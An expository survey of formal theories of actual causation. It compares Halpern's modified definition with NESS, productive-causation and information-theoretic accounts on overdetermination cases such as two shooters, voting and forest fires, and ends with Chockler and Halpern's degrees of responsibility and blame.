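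Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, suggests two remedies. The first makes strong preferences part of the context, so that Jack can choose whether to vote but can't vote Democrat. Jill's abstention is then a cause, but Jack's is not. The second ranks situations by how normal they are and accepts a witness only if it describes a situation at least as normal as the actual one. Jack voting Democrat would be highly abnormal, so his abstention no longer counts as a cause. Halpern finds the second remedy more natural because it allows for degrees of loyalty.

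However, judgments about normality can decide the verdict. *Causality, Harm, and Elections* (Lang, 2026) considers Ralph Nader's candidacy in the 2000 American presidential election, assuming that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush if Nader had not run. Nader's candidacy was a cause of Bush's victory if it was more normal for him not to run, but not if it was more normal for him to run, as he had in 1996.

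Lang's example from France shows why one might still want to consider normality. In 2002 the socialist Lionel Jospin narrowly missed the second round of the presidential election. A simple counterfactual test counts several other candidates as causes, because Jospin would probably have gone through if any one of them had not run. But most people blamed Christiane Taubira, whose small party usually supported the socialists instead of running its own candidate.

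### Adding variables to the forest fire

Besides deciding what each contributor could have done, the modeller chooses whether to include variables for how the outcome came about. Adding them can change the verdict even in a symmetric case.

When either the lightning or the match is enough to burn down the forest, each is part of a cause under the modified definition. Suppose the modeller adds three variables, each 1 or 0, for whether the fire comes from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The forest burns if any of the three is 1. In the actual case, only the variable for "both" is 1.

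To test whether the lightning is a cause, we hold "match alone" at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning. "Both" becomes 0 and "lightning alone" stays at 0. With all three at 0, the forest survives, so the lightning is a cause by itself. The same argument, with "lightning alone" held at 0, shows that the match is also a cause by itself.

Now suppose the modeller adds only "match alone", so that the forest burns if lightning strikes or if "match alone" is 1. The lightning is still a cause by itself, for the same reason, but the match is not, because removing it has no effect while the lightning strikes. AC3 excludes the pair because changing the lightning is enough to prevent the fire if we hold "match alone" at 0. All three definitions agree on this model, in which the match has the same role as Billy's throw in the model of the broken bottle.

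| Variables added | Lightning (modified definition) | Match (modified definition) |
|---|---|---|
| none | part of a cause | part of a cause |
| "lightning alone", "match alone" and "both" | a cause | a cause |
| "match alone" only | a cause | not part of a cause |

The forest burns under the same combinations of lightning and match in all three models. Halpern nevertheless regards the different verdicts as a feature of his definition. He argues that including the three variables in the model suggests that we care about how the fire came about. Without the lightning, there would still have been a fire, but it would have come about differently. If we care only about whether the fire was due to lightning, we include only "match alone".

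The argument for the three-variable model is reasonable, but the argument for the one-variable model is harder to accept. Being interested only in the lightning is no reason to think that the match did nothing, a conclusion that would help the arsonist's defence.

### Counters, lights and railway tracks

Adding a variable to the model doesn't always change the verdict. When two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, each vote is a cause under the older definitions and part of a cause under the modified one, whether or not the model includes Halpern and Pearl's tabulating machine. Holding the machine's total at 2 doesn't make either vote a cause by itself under the modified definition, because the measure then passes however the two people vote.

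Adding the machine to the model does change the verdict under some other definitions. Under Pearl's earlier "causal beam" definition, nothing then causes the measure to pass. The philosopher Ned Hall's "H-account" doesn't count either vote as a cause, because it lets us remove the other vote only if the total stays the same, and removing a vote changes the total. Halpern and Pearl think this condition is too strict, because one can always imagine that changing one thing has some slight effect on another.

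But the verdict depends on how the machine shows its total. Suppose it has two lights instead of a counter, one for exactly one vote and one for two, and the measure passes if either is on. Both people vote, so only the second light is on. If we hold the first light off and remove one vote, the second light also goes off and the measure fails. Each vote is therefore a cause by itself under the modified definition, even though the lights give the same information as the counter.

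The reverse happens in the forest fire case if we replace the three variables with a single variable whose values are "neither", "lightning alone", "match alone" and "both". The lightning and the match then go back to being parts of a cause, because only separate variables let us hold one route to the fire closed while another changes.

Hall's railway example follows this pattern. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. If the model has one variable for which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If the model has separate variables for whether the train goes left and whether it goes right, flipping the switch is a cause under all three definitions, because when we hold "goes left" at 0 and remove the flip, the train takes neither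 track and so doesn't arrive.

In 2001 Halpern and Pearl discussed a two-variable model of the tracks and asked whether a change in representation could turn a non-cause into a cause. They answered that the change is more than one of representation, because two variables represent two independent mechanisms, either of which could fail without affecting the other. On this view, we may use two variables for the machine's lights if one bulb can burn out while the other still works. Halpern adds that a new variable can't just be defined as a combination of the old ones, because we must be able to intervene on it. "Match alone" therefore has to refer to something that could have gone differently, such as whether the burning match sets fire to the trees around it.

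### The ranch vote

When the outcome follows from a complicated rule, the wording of the rule can suggest different variables. Clark Glymour and colleagues describe five people on a ranch who vote on whether to stay around the campfire or go on a round-up. They decide as follows:

- If the first two people agree, the group does what they want.
- If the last four agree and the first person disagrees with them, the group does what the first person wants.
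- Otherwise, the majority decides.

The first two people vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up. If the first person had voted for the campfire, the majority would have won and the group would have stayed, so his vote is a but-for cause. If the second person alone had switched, the last four would all have voted against the first person, who would then have got his way, and the group would still have gone.

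Under both the original and updated definitions, all five votes are causes of the round-up, including the three for the campfire. To test the third person's vote, we first switch the second person's vote to the campfire. The first person is then alone against the other four, in which case he gets his way, so the outcome is still the round-up. If the third person now switches to the round-up, the other four no longer agree, so the majority decides and chooses the campfire.

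Halpern at first reported that only the first person's vote is a cause under the modified definition. *What caused what?* (2017) notes that his later book corrects this. The second person's vote also forms a conjunctive cause with each of the three votes for the campfire, since changing both votes in any of these pairs would have kept the group at home. So under the modified definition, the three opponents of the round-up also had a part in causing it.

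Halpern's intuition is that only the first two votes are causes. He gets this result by adding a variable for each of the three rules that records whether the rule applies and which outcome it supports. We can then hold the second rule's variable at "does not apply" and switch the second person's vote. The first two people no longer agree, so the majority decides and the group stays. The second person's vote is now a cause by itself. The other three votes are not causes, because the agreement between the first two decides the outcome however the others vote.

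He then describes the rule in another way. The group goes on the round-up in either of two situations:

- The first person votes for it, unless the second person votes against it and exactly one of the last three votes for it.
- The first person votes against it, but the second person and exactly two of the last three vote for it.

This gives the same decision for all 32 ways that five people can vote. But if we add variables for these two conditions instead of the original three rules, all five votes are causes under the updated definition. Halpern thinks this is reasonable, because the description of how the decision came about now includes the last three people's votes.

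*What caused what?* objects that the added variables arguably only build the desired result into the model. Its own account of causation, which draws on integrated information theory, identifies the first two votes together as the cause without them. But Halpern's two descriptions show that the list of votes and decisions isn't enough to determine the cause. If the ranchers really check first whether the first two people agree, a model can reasonably include that fact about their procedure. If they have only a table of 32 outcomes, it is hard to see what would justify choosing one description over the other.

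### What limits the modeller's freedom?

Halpern accepts that his definitions give verdicts only relative to a model. He considers this an advantage because people who agree on the definition can argue about which model represents the world better, as lawyers already do. The BSPS reviewers of his book *Actual Causality* don't expect any theory to produce agreement on every case, but they do expect it to give an unambiguous answer in the cases it is meant for.

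Some ways of changing the verdict are illegitimate. One could make Billy's throw a cause of the bottle's breaking by adding a route from the throw to the bottle that doesn't depend on whether his rock hit. Halpern says this seems like cheating, because it changes what happens when Billy throws. He therefore considers only *conservative extensions*, which add variables without changing how the old variables affect one another.

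Even with this restriction, the verdict isn't stable. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the man who drinks it survives.

- If the model contains only the antidote and the man's survival, the antidote is not a cause, because he survives either way.
- Add a variable for whether an assassin poisons the coffee. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is antidote, which has the same form as the equation for the two shooters. The antidote is now a cause under the updated definition and part of a cause under the modified one.
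- Add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Its actual value is 0, and we can hold it there, so the antidote stops counting.

Adding a second possible assassin, with his own variable, would start the cycle again. Halpern uses a more abstract construction to prove that the verdict under the updated definition can alternate this way forever.

He also proves that normality can stop the alternation. Suppose that whenever an added variable departs from its equation, we treat the situation as less normal than what actually happened. Then a single event that isn't a cause can't become one, however many variables we add. A conjunction of events can become a cause, but it can't lose that status and then regain it. This is why possible assassins don't matter if it is normal for them to be absent.

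Halpern admits that the assumption is strong, and it is awkward for his modified definition. To show that the lightning is a cause by itself, we had to suppose that a match fell in a dry forest without lightning and that the forest didn't burn. If this is too abnormal to consider, the lightning is again only part of a cause. But to show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we have to suppose that she didn't throw and that Billy's perfectly aimed rock still didn't hit. Dyrkolbotn objects that the model makes this impossible. Anyone who excludes the supposition about the forest therefore needs a reason to allow the one about the bottle.

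Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) describe more practical limits in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. The modeller chooses the variables, they point out, but the world determines the equations, which one can in principle check by intervening. A lawyer has good grounds to reject any one of the models if the verdict keeps changing as variables are added, and strong reason to accept the verdict if it settles down. A lawyer who claims that one shooter rather than the other killed the victim also needs a variable that distinguishes the two possibilities, such as the side from which the bullet entered. There is no such evidence when both bullets reach the heart together.

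Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss the range of values each variable can take. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order their soldiers to march, and the soldiers obey the major if the two disagree. If each officer's only possible values are "orders them to march" and "gives no order", the model can't represent a disagreement, so it can't show that the major's order takes priority. By the same reasoning, a model of the river should include every amount that company A could really have dumped. So the companies' lawyers can't choose the range to suit themselves, although it may still seem odd that B's status depends on it.

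Halpern and Hitchcock say that different variables should not stand for logically related events. If one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, it makes no sense to set the first to 0 and the second to 1. This seems to count against Halpern's three-variable model of the forest fire, since a fire can't come from the lightning alone and also from both the lightning and the match. If we follow the rule strictly, these possibilities should be values of a single variable, and the lightning and the match are again only parts of a cause. To treat each as a cause by itself, a modeller would need evidence of physically separate processes, any of which could have failed while the others continued.

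## Is being part of a cause a lesser status?

Taken literally, the modified definition implies that neither shooter caused the man's death. The cause is the two shots together, and each shot is only part of it. This can make each shooter's role sound lesser, as though each had done only half of the killing.

Halpern doesn't use "part of a cause" to mean a lesser status. He says that what we call causes in everyday language often correspond to parts of causes under his definition. So someone who says the first shooter killed the man is right, and under the definition, the first shot is part of a cause. The word "part" adds that stopping this shot would not have been enough to save the man.

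Treating "part of a cause" as a lower rank would also have an absurd result. Shots count as causes by themselves when they could kill only together, so a shooter whose bullet could not have killed the man alone would rank above one whose bullet could have.

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, the philosopher Sander Beckers reads "part of a cause" as simply "cause" when he discusses examples, though he keeps the two apart in his theorems. He credits the suggestion to Halpern's book, *Actual Causality*. This brings the definition closer to ordinary speech, but it seems to give up the advantage Halpern claimed for it, which was to separate cases where either event is enough from cases that take both. If we call every part a cause, we say that each shot caused the death in both shootings.

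The information is still there, though, in how the causes are grouped. The list of causes has one entry with two members if either bullet is enough, and two entries with one member each if it takes both. We can call all the shooters causes and consult the list when we want to know how the death could have been prevented.

### The obedient gang

Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality*, conclude that Halpern's basic theory has implausible results in simple cases of overdetermination. In the BSPS version of the review, however, they describe the theory's verdict on the two shooters without objecting to it, and they call each shot a "partial cause".

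Their objection concerns a gang whose leader orders the others to join him in a murder. They obey, everyone shoots at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. With only one henchman, the case is the same as that of the captain who fired alongside his rifleman. Stopping the leader is enough to save the victim, so the leader is the only cause and the henchman is not even part of a cause.

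Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. They ask whom a jury should convict, and what a court in The Hague should do with subordinates who were sure to obey. They would reject any theory with this consequence unless someone can supply a plausible general principle that separates responsibility from causation.

They also argue that probability doesn't help. Suppose the henchman obeys only with probability *p*. Halpern's method is to divide the situation into deterministic cases and apply the definition to each. In the cases where the henchman obeys, his shot is not a cause, for the reason just given. In the others, he doesn't shoot, and his not shooting isn't a cause of the death either. So the probability that he was a cause is 0 whatever *p* is, and he has no blame by Halpern's measure.

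The reviewers report that Halpern, in a personal communication, endorsed the verdict for this structure. They grant that it suits machines, because if one component is stuck and forces a second to stick, the repair is to replace the first. But a jury isn't looking for the cheapest repair, and the verdict seems wrong for the gang. Giving the leader's order and his shot separate variables makes the henchman part of a cause again, as it did for the captain's rifleman.

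The objection is therefore to leaving a killer out of the cause altogether. It gives no reason to think that counting the killer as part of the cause is not enough.

### Mackie, Lewis, Schaffer and Swanson

Philosophers disagreed about symmetric cases well before Halpern's definition. J. L. Mackie held that the cause is the cluster of both shots taken together. Lewis had no firm view on whether each shot is a cause, and insisted only that either both are or neither is.

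Lewis's 1973 theory of causation implies that neither shot is a cause. The theory requires a chain of actual events from the cause to the effect, in which each event depends on the one before. Andreas and Günther explain in *Actual Causation* (2022) that no such chain leads from either shot to the death, because the other bullet would have killed the man anyway. They object that the death surely had a cause. One could answer with Mackie's view that the two shots together caused it.

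Schaffer calls this kind of view collectivism and defends individualism, the view that each shot is a cause. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, quotes Schaffer's dilemma for collectivists. If each shot by itself causes nothing, it is a mystery where the two together get their power to kill. If each shot causes part of the death, it is hard to see why that shot isn't a cause of the death. Schaffer also argues that a complete process runs from each contributor to the outcome. A bullet from each gun reached the heart uninterrupted.

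The dilemma is a weak objection to Halpern's account. In his model the pair has no power that the single shots lack, since by the equation *D* = *A* or *B* either bullet could kill by itself. The pair counts as a cause because the man would have lived only if neither shot had been fired. The argument from complete processes is harder to dismiss, because it rests on something that is true of each shot regardless of what the other shooter did.

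Swanson proposes a third view, on which it is indeterminate whether the first shot was causally relevant to the death, and likewise for the second. It is determinate, however, that the death was due to the fact that at least one shooter fired. This view treats the shots alike, as Lewis required, without saying whether both were causes or neither was.

His main argument against Schaffer is that individualism makes the two kinds of shooting look the same. Causal knowledge should help us predict what would have happened otherwise, but if all we know is that each shot was a cause, we can't tell whether stopping one shooter would have saved the man. Halpern values his own distinction for the same reason.

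Swanson also warns against the philosopher Alvin Goldman's compromise, which treats votes in such cases as a weaker kind of cause that he called partial or contributory. Swanson replies that saying a shot partially caused the death describes the other shooting, in which it took both bullets to kill the man. This is a good reason to avoid Rosenberg and Glymour's phrase "partial cause", which suggests that each shot supplied only a share of what was needed.

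Swanson's view and Halpern's are closer than they look. "At least one of them fired" is false only if neither fired, which is also the situation Halpern considers when he sets both *A* and *B* to 0. Swanson calls what was removed a disjunction, and Halpern calls it a conjunction. They disagree about whether a disjunction can be a cause, and Halpern and Pearl had decided against allowing disjunctive causes.

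It is less clear where the indeterminacy comes from. In Swanson's leading example, two star athletes, Al and Betty, play for different teams, the Angels and the Brewers, and both teams miss the championship. If Al and Betty had been teammates, their team would have won, but nothing settles which team that would have been. So it is indeterminate whether their separation caused the Angels to miss the championship. With the shooters, by contrast, we know what would have happened if the first had held fire, if the second had, and if both had. If it is still indeterminate whether the first shot caused the death, the indeterminacy must come from the word "cause".

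### Does each member cause what the group causes?

Much of this dispute concerns the seemingly obvious principle that if several events together cause an outcome, each of them causes it. Read literally, the modified definition violates this principle when either shot would have sufficed, because it counts the two shots together as a cause of the death but neither shot individually. It also violates the converse, that if each of several events causes an outcome, they cause it together. When both bullets are needed, each shot is a cause, but AC3 excludes the pair. Andreas and Günther find this peculiar.

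Their own analysis satisfies both principles in the two shootings. It removes enough information that the model no longer determines whether the man dies, then puts one event back to see whether his death follows. If either bullet is enough, we can remove everything except the equation *D* = *A* or *B*. When we put back *A* = 1, the death follows, and it still follows if we also restore any of the other facts. So the first shot is a cause. If it takes both bullets, we keep *B* = 1 along with the equation for *D* and remove the rest, and restoring *A* = 1 again brings about the death. The final version of their analysis counts each shot and the pair as causes in both shootings. The drawback, again, is that the two shootings get the same verdict.

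The principle needs at least one restriction, because a group can include members that contribute nothing, like the sneeze that accompanied the lit cigarette. It is plausible only for groups in which every member is needed for the group to be a cause, and AC3 guarantees that conjunctive causes meet this condition.

Even with the restriction, the answer depends on what we mean by causing. Some things are true of a group but of none of its members, and making a difference can be one of them. When Mr. B wins 11–0, any six of his voters could have defeated him by switching, but no single voter could have. If causing an outcome means making a difference to it, the principle is false and the modified definition correctly violates it.

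Contributing to an outcome is different. If a group has no unnecessary members, every member contributes, since the group could do without anyone who didn't. If causing means contributing, the principle is true, and "part of a cause" is the formal term for a contributor. This explains how Halpern and Beckers can accept the same verdicts from the definition but describe them differently. Which of the two meanings ordinary speakers have in mind is an empirical question.

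### Accounts on which each shot is a cause

The NESS test is the best-known account on which each shot is a cause by itself. As Halpern states Wright's version, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred, and the set is sufficient for the outcome but would not be without that event. The first shooter's shot meets this test in a set of its own, because the shot is sufficient for the death and an empty set is not.

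Halpern notes that the test is much in the spirit of Mackie's INUS condition, which defines a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

He objects that the NESS test doesn't define "sufficient". Poisoned tea may seem sufficient to kill the woman who drinks it. But if some people are immune to the poison, we have to add that she isn't one of them, and it isn't obvious where to stop adding conditions. The same is true of a bullet, which kills only if the victim isn't wearing a vest.

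Causal models can supply the missing definition, but they supply more than one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* distinguishes six kinds of sufficiency, and the choice among them decides what to say about the shooters. Two of them are enough to show this:

- *Actual weak sufficiency*: the outcome follows if we set the chosen events and leave everything else in the context as it was.
- *Direct sufficiency*: the outcome follows if we set the chosen events, whatever values the other variables take.

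Beckers then asks whether a set stops being sufficient when we replace the candidate cause with an alternative. Under actual weak sufficiency, if we replace *A* = 1 with *A* = 0, the man still dies because the second shooter still fires. So *A* = 0 also counts as "sufficient" for the death, and the first shot is not a cause by itself. Only changing both shots makes a difference. Beckers proves that this version of the NESS idea is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition.

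Under direct sufficiency, the first shooter's firing (*A* = 1) is sufficient for the death whatever the second shooter does. His not firing (*A* = 0) is not sufficient, because the second shooter might not fire either. The first shot is therefore a cause by itself. So the dispute is about whether we take the second shot for granted when we ask what the first was sufficient for. Beckers recommends a definition that agrees with direct sufficiency about the two shooters and also makes the obedient henchman a cause.

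Beckers has separately proposed a counterfactual NESS definition, which *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) restates. It requires the event to be a NESS cause of the outcome along some path through the model, where sufficiency means direct sufficiency at each step. It also requires that some alternative to the event would not be a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it.

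In Lee and Bareinboim's example, two independent fires reach a building, and either would burn it down. The equation is *Y* = *X*₁ or *X*₂, where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are both 1. The first condition holds because *X*₁ = 1 is directly sufficient for *Y* = 1 and the empty set is not. The second also holds. If *X*₁ had been 0, the building would still have burned, but *X*₁ = 0 would have had no part in it. *X*₁ = 0 is not sufficient by itself, and adding *X*₂ = 1 gives a set that would be sufficient without *X*₁ = 0. So the first fire is a cause, and by the same argument so is the second.

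### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's own definition combines two ideas about causation. One is dependence, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without the cause. The other is production, which asks whether the cause brought the outcome about through a series of intermediate steps. An event *X* = *x* is a cause of *Y* = *y* if there is some alternative value *x′* that meets three conditions:

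- *C1, dependence.* The outcome disappears if we set *X* to *x′* and perhaps give new values to some other variables, the witness. We may use only variables that setting *X* to *x′* would leave unchanged. No smaller set of these variables may be enough to remove the outcome.
- *C2, production.* There is a path from *X* to *Y* on which every intermediate variable changes under the alterations in C1 and is itself a cause of the outcome.
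- *C3, asymmetry.* In the model where *X* is *x′*, that value does not itself satisfy C1 and C2 as a cause of the outcome.

C1 holds because the building survives when we set *X*₁ and *X*₂ to 0. We need both changes because either fire alone would burn the building, and we may change *X*₂ because putting out the first fire doesn't affect the second. C2 holds automatically because nothing lies between the first fire and the building. C3 holds because, if *X*₁ were 0, its being 0 would not cause the building to burn. Changing *X*₁ back to 1 guarantees that the building burns, whatever we do to *X*₂. So each fire is a cause by itself.

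The restriction on the witness distinguishes these fires from a switch, such as the one in Hall's railway example. If each track has its own variable, the equation for the train's arrival has the same form as the equation for the building. But flipping the switch changes both variables, so neither can be in the witness. The flip is therefore not a cause of the arrival, although it was one under the modified definition. Lee and Bareinboim say that theirs is, to their knowledge, the first definition based on standard causal models to classify switches, preemption and symmetric overdetermination correctly.

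For the two fires, however, the new definition differs from Halpern's mainly in labeling. Under C1, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are a minimal set of changes that would have saved the building. Halpern's modified definition treats this whole set as the cause, a conjunctive one. Lee and Bareinboim call one member the cause and put the other in the witness, then do the same with the roles reversed. They leave joint causes to future work, so they don't say whether the two fires together are also a cause.

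They compare five approaches and mark all of them correct on symmetric overdetermination, noting that the modified definition succeeds only through causes with several variables. So they evidently don't regard being part of a cause as a wrong answer. Under their definition too, the obedient henchman's shot isn't part of a cause. For his shot to make a difference, we would have to change the leader's as well, and changing the leader's is enough by itself, so C1 fails.

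### One cause, but undetermined which

*What caused what?*, by Larissa Albantakis and colleagues, starts from the rule that an outcome has only one actual cause, which may consist of several events. Their account measures how much the outcome tells us about each candidate. Suppose that all four combinations of firing and not firing are equally likely beforehand. If either bullet is enough, learning that the man died raises the probability that the first shooter fired from 1/2 to 2/3. The strength of the link is the logarithm of that ratio:

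log₂(2/3 ÷ 1/2) = log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits

The second shot gets the same score, and so does the pair, because the probability that both men fired rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But a minimality condition excludes the pair, because either shot alone scores as high. The verdict is therefore that the cause is one shot or the other, with nothing to determine which. If both bullets are needed, the probability that both men fired rises from 1/4 to 1. The pair then scores 2 bits, more than either shot, so the pair is the cause.

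This reverses the grouping in the modified definition, because *What caused what?* groups the factors that were enough to produce the outcome, whereas the modified definition groups those that would have had to be different to prevent it.

| Account | If either shot is enough, the cause is | If it takes both shots, the cause is |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's 1973 theory | neither shot | each shot |
| Modified definition | the pair, with each shot as a part | each shot |
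| NESS and counterfactual NESS | each shot | each shot |
| Productive actual causation | each shot | each shot |
| Andreas and Günther | each shot, and also the pair | each shot, and also the pair |
| *What caused what?* | one shot, undetermined which | the pair |

Albantakis and colleagues prove that the cause of an election victory is always a set of exactly as many winning votes as the rule requires. When Mr. B wins 11–0, six of the eleven votes caused his victory, but which six is undetermined. Learning that he won doubles the probability that six particular people all voted for him, from 1/64 to 1/32. For five people the probability slightly less than doubles, and for seven it also doubles, so minimality favours the smaller set of six. The modified definition picks out the same sets of six but counts every one of them as a cause.

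The account treats effects separately from causes. Each of the eleven votes has Mr. B's victory as its actual effect, because each made his victory more likely. So a voter can say that her vote had the effect of electing him, but nobody can say whether it was among the six that caused him to win. In ordinary speech, having the effect of electing him and causing him to win sound like the same thing. Separating them allows for two common reactions to a landslide, that every vote counted and that most of them weren't needed. But the indeterminacy about which votes caused the win depends on the rule that there can be only one cause, and someone willing to let an outcome have several causes has no reason to accept that rule.

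### The needless antidote

Calling each shot a cause raises a harder problem. In the earlier example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. If we include a variable for the assassin, the model is the same as the model of the two shooters except for the variable names. So if an account relies only on the equations and the actual values, and counts each shot as a cause of the death, it must also count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival. But most people would say the antidote did nothing, since there was no poison for it to work on.

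The antidote is a cause of the man's survival under the NESS test, the counterfactual NESS definition and productive actual causation. *What caused what?* points out that its model of poison and antidote is an "or" equation with one variable's labels swapped. On that account, it would be undetermined whether the man survived because of the antidote or because of the absence of poison.

Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause of the man's survival, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern thinks this is not so unreasonable, because the man would have died if the assassin had poisoned the coffee and the bodyguard had done nothing. This sounds milder than saying that the antidote saved him, but only if being part of a cause is less than being a cause. For anyone who follows Beckers and treats the two as the same, the wording doesn't make the verdict more reasonable.

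Halpern's other reply is that we know things about a case that the equations leave out. Perhaps we don't need a cause for something we expected all along. He applies the same normality rule that removed Jack's abstention from the causes of the Republican victory. To show that the antidote mattered, we have to suppose that the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing. That is not at least as normal as what happened, so the antidote is not even part of a cause. To show that the shots mattered, we suppose that neither man fires, which is surely at least as normal as two men shooting a third, so each shot is still part of a cause.

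This rule separates the two cases, but it has a drawback when the contributors do what everyone expects. The BSPS review describes Halpern's example of a gardener who waters her plants. Neglecting them would be less normal, so under this rule her watering is not a cause of their survival. The same applies to a firing squad that carries out a lawful order, because it would be less normal for both riflemen to disobey.

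Halpern's remedy is to compare the candidate causes and prefer the one with the most normal witness, even if that witness is less normal than what happened. The gardener then counts as a cause again, since a neglectful gardener is more normal than soil without nutrients. The riflemen may not, because the captain's order is also a candidate, and a captain who gives no order is probably more normal than two riflemen who both ignore one.

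## How much responsibility does each contributor bear?

Whichever definition we use, a voter for Mr. B has the same causal status at 9–2 as at 11–0. But Mr. B had more votes to spare at 11–0, so her vote seems to have mattered less. Chockler and Halpern measure this with the *degree of responsibility*, which for any cause is

1/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. A but-for cause has degree 1, because *N* is 0. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

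If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his voters is decisive and has degree of responsibility 1. If he wins 9–2, three of his other voters must switch before a given vote becomes decisive, so the degree is 1/4. At 11–0, five must switch and the degree is 1/6, and at 1001–0 it would be 1/501. If ten shooters each fire a shot that would have killed the man by itself, nine must hold fire before the tenth makes a difference, so each has degree 1/10.

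The modified definition doesn't let us switch other people's votes while we test one, so it needs a different count. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give the degree as 1/*k*. Here *k* is the number of events in the conjunctive cause plus the number of variables held fixed, for whichever cause and witness make this total smallest. With votes there is nothing to hold fixed, so *k* is just the size of the conjunctive cause. If Mr. B received *v* votes and needed *q*, each of his voters has degree

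1/(*v* − *q* + 1)

This again gives 1 for a 6–5 vote, 1/4 for 9–2 and 1/6 for 11–0. For the shooters, *v* is 10 and *q* is 1, so each again has degree 1/10.

### Degrees are not shares

Degrees of responsibility don't always add up to 1, so a degree of 1/6 does not mean a sixth of the responsibility. At 11–0, the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and at 6–5 the six majority voters' degrees add up to 6. In general, if *v* people vote for the winner and *q* votes are needed to win, the total is *v*/(*v* − *q* + 1), which equals 1 only if a single contribution is enough. One shot is enough in the case of the ten shooters, so their degrees add up to 1, as shares would.

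The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, is one way to divide a fixed total. If Mr. B's votes arrive one at a time in random order, a voter's Shapley value is the probability that hers is the sixth, which secures his victory. At 11–0, each of the eleven voters is equally likely to be sixth, so each gets 1/11. At 6–5, each of his six voters gets 1/6.

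| Case | Degree of responsibility | Sum of degrees | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. B wins 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Mr. B wins 9–2 | 1/4 | 9/4 | 1/9 |
| Mr. B wins 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| Ten shooters, any one enough | 1/10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Ten shooters, all needed | 1 | 10 | 1/10 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close a contributor was to being decisive. The Shapley value splits something, such as a bill for damages, among everyone who contributed. It can't replace the degree of responsibility because, as the last two rows show, it gives ten equal contributors a tenth each whether one bullet is enough or all ten are needed.

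Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, argue that a voter's share of responsibility is derived from the absolute amount the voter bears. Suppose three people all vote for a bill. Each has a third of the responsibility under either majority or unanimity rule, but under unanimity any one of them could have stopped the bill, so each seems to bear a larger absolute amount.

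Their own measure of a voter's responsibility is the fraction of sufficient groups that needed her, where a sufficient group is any group of the bill's actual supporters that would have been enough to pass it. Under majority rule there are four such groups, namely the three pairs and the full trio. Only the two pairs that include her needed her, so her responsibility is 1/2. Under unanimity the only sufficient group is the full trio, which needed her, so her responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the same two numbers.

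The measures can give very different results in larger groups. If ten people vote for a proposal that needs one vote, 1,023 different groups of them would have been enough to pass it, and a given voter is necessary only to the group containing her alone. Felsenthal and Machover's measure therefore gives her 1/1023, while her degree of responsibility is 1/10. Their measure treats all the ways the proposal could have passed as equally likely, whereas the degree of responsibility depends only on the nearest situation in which her vote would have been decisive. Neither choice is obviously right, so it is probably best not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

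Felsenthal and Machover also found that, under a relative measure proposed by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, a voter's share of the responsibility can fall when he gains votes. Suppose seven voters have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, a bill needs 11, and everyone supports it. The largest voter's share is 11/23. If he buys one of the single votes and casts all 7 for the bill, his share falls to 17/36. The Shapley value avoids this paradox, since his value rises from 11/21 to 8/15. His degree of responsibility is 1 both times, because the bill can't pass without him.

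### A single cause with degree 1/2

The lightning's degree of responsibility for the forest fire is 1/2 in both the simpler model and the finer one, which has separate variables for "lightning alone", "match alone" and "both". In the simpler model, the lightning and the match form a cause with two members and nothing is held fixed, so *k* = 2. In the finer model, the lightning is a cause by itself, but to show this we have to hold "match alone" at 0. One event plus one held variable again makes *k* = 2.

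This suggests that it matters little whether a contributor is called a cause or part of a cause. Part of a cause can have the same degree of responsibility as a cause by itself. Only a but-for cause has degree 1, and a cause by itself can fall well short of that.

The result depends on counting the variables that we hold fixed, even if their values don't change. Chockler and Halpern's rule counts only the variables whose values change, so the lightning's degree would rise from 1/2 to 1 in the finer model. The same problem arises in their example where Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Their introduction gives Suzy's throw degree 1/2, but it has degree 1 in their model that records which rock hits, because "Billy's rock hits" keeps its actual value of 0. They can restore 1/2 by ruling out situations in which Billy's accurate throw misses. *Causality and Responsibility for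 Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) instead bases the degree on the size of the smallest witness, which also gives Suzy 1/2. This is still a little odd, because Suzy broke the bottle without help but has the same degree as each of two shooters whose bullets arrive together.

Charging for held variables doesn't always keep the degree stable, either. Suppose a voting machine has a separate light for each winning total from 6 to 11, and Mr. B wins if any of them is on. If the vote is 11–0, only the light for 11 is on. If we then hold the light for 10 off and remove one vote, no light is on and he loses. Each vote is now a cause by itself with *k* = 2, so its degree has risen from 1/6 to 1/2. The forest fire example avoids this increase only because it has just two contributors. So the degree can depend heavily on the choice of variables, although it doesn't depend on the word "part".

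### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know exactly what happened and how the outcome depended on it. Someone deciding whether to act usually doesn't know this. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect. We list the situations the agent considers possible before acting, each with a probability, and work out the degree of responsibility the act would have in each:

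blame = sum over situations of (probability × degree of responsibility)

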